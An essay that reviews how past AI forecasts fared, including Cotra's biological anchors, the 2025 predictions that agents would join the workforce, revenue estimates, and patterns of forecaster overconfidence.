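In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors", such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She used these to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Her median estimate for when such an AI could be trained, based on the expected growth of effective computation, was about 2050.

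Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's model has held up well. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her main error was expecting better algorithms to make training only 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual factor was about 3. Effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she assumed. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold gap, or roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

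Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had improved about 1.7 times a year. She used a lower rate for human-level AI, partly because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they could on a narrow task like image recognition. In fact, algorithms improved faster at the frontier, where there was more left to improve.

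Cotra's forecast now looks about 20 years too late, although human-level AI has not yet arrived, so this judgment relies on newer forecasts. Algorithmic progress in her forecasting model reduces the computation needed for training, so her main mistake was to underrate future base models. Even if non-model gains, such as harnesses and longer reasoning, were worth a twentyfold increase in training computation, they would have made her date only about 2.3 years earlier.

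*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* leaves room for a larger contribution from sources other than the AI models themselves. It updates a later forecasting model by Tom Davidson in two main ways. It raises the growth in effective computation from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, and it lowers the estimated computation needed for human-level AI from 10³⁶ to 10³² operations because AI can already do perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the tasks in AI research. At 12-fold growth, that ten-thousandfold reduction equals 3.7 years of growth. AI may have become useful with less computation than Davidson expected because the models were better or because people gave them good tools, and the update doesn't separate these two explanations.

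Cotra's model had other weak inputs. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* points out that she estimated how much less efficient AI was than the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys. That method would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier. Another reader suspects that social pressure favored a reasonable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted another input if her estimate for algorithms had been right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts this because she used the only suitable study he knows of from that time.

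### Agents that were supposed to join the workforce

The best-known forecasts that overestimated AI tools were about autonomous work. Sam Altman predicted that agents might join the workforce in 2025. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world that year, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

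A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Programmers had capable agents, but other workers had nothing comparable. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had overpredicted and spoke instead of a "Decade of the Agent".

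These forecasters overestimated how well AI could act, which is different from overestimating its value as an adviser. A chatbot that could explain a form well might still be unable to fill it in on a website. The forecasting errors of 2025 are therefore weak evidence about whether people underrate tool AI.

Some people who expected fast progress avoided this mistake. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described personal agents that were unreliable and little used, alongside coding agents that were starting to change programming. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges both descriptions broadly accurate.

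By late 2026 OpenAI was selling agents that shop and send email, so Weil's forecast seems to have been about a year too early. Altman had also predicted that agents would materially change what companies produce. This has happened at some software companies, but there is little evidence of it elsewhere. Newport's statement that nobody knows how to build digital employees now looks too strong for short jobs, but it is still reasonable for longer ones, since OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

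It is hard to tell how much AI agents improved between 2025 and 2026 because of better models, and how much because of the software around them. One of Newport's readers changed their mind after seeing OpenClaw, an agent from November 2025 that people can run on a home computer. The reader thought its makers had cleverly combined ordinary software with existing AI, which would be a gain from software. But companies also released better models during those months, and nobody seems to have tested the new agents with the old models.

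Some forecasts for 2026 were also too high. A timelines model behind *AI 2027* implied that by the end of the year AI would have a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80 per cent success rate. In November METR reported that public models had reached 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, and their horizon at 80 per cent must be shorter.

### Use, money and benefits

Forecasts of how people would use and pay for AI were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have produced a forecast more than a third too low.

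The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to call computers and advancing technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

Revenue shows that people bought more AI than forecasters expected, but not why, since better models, better products and faster adoption would all raise it. Revenue also doesn't show how much customers gained, because a company can pay for accounts that its staff hardly use. Measured gains in national productivity are still small, so the trillions Benioff predicted have not yet appeared.

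Forecasts of how much AI tools help their users are the most direct test of whether people underrate them, and these have been both too high and too low. The AI Futures Project found that AI had helped AI researchers less by the end of 2025 than *AI 2027* had predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was already helping at the start of the year. By contrast, respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. According to Epoch AI, many of them had not expected models to help non-experts much, so they may have underrated the tools' value to beginners.

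### What forecasters knew about tools

Some forecasters expected gains from outside the base model. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then work in groups of agents. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that these technical forecasts held up, but that most of the essay's political and cultural ones did not. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters thought that progress in enhancements made after training was more likely to speed up sharply than growth in computing hardware.

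Even so, forecasters may have underestimated how large these gains would be. Past results rarely show whether they did, because a benchmark's top score comes from the best combination of model, harness and computation, and doesn't show how much each contributed. The Olympiad result, for example, came after developers had both trained models to reason and let them think for longer. Epoch AI estimates that these two changes contributed about equally to the improvement in early reasoning models, but nobody has made a similar estimate for most of the results that surprised forecasters.

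Forecasters could make their track records more informative by giving two predictions for each benchmark, one for the best model in a fixed harness with a fixed budget and one for the best system of any kind. If only the second turned out too low, they would have underrated tools. If both were too low by the same amount, they would more likely have underrated the models.

### Overconfidence and famous misses

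In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) found that his readers were overconfident, whether they expected AI to take everyone's job or thought it would never be useful. He had asked them for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

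Forecasters who keep missing in the same direction should shift their forecasts to correct for it, but misses in both directions are a reason to widen the ranges. The superforecasters' record on AI tests up to 2025 is a good reason for them to raise their forecasts. Respondents to the 2025 survey were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, which mainly supports wider ranges.

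The forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Like Cotra, Moravec compared growing computing power with the human brain's, but the 1988 forecast was much too early. A writer can make forecasters look too cautious by citing Cotra or too bold by citing Moravec. The annual State of AI Report avoids this by grading every prediction it makes. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, though these totals don't show how many of the failed predictions were too bold.

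Timing adds another bias. A forecast that an event will happen in 2060 can be proved too late in 2028, if the event happens then, but it can't be proved too early until 2060 has passed. A record scored today will therefore contain too many forecasts that proved too slow. This doesn't affect questions with a fixed deadline, such as the MATH score, so they are better evidence that people underestimated AI.

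Common assumptions have also changed since 2022, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2060 is no longer a fair measure of them. Superforecasters used to expect slower progress than experts, but in spring 2026 their median date for an 80 per cent success rate on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three dates may still be too late, because on METR's current trend, the length of task that AI can complete at that success rate would rise from Mythos's 3.1 hours to eight by about October 2026.
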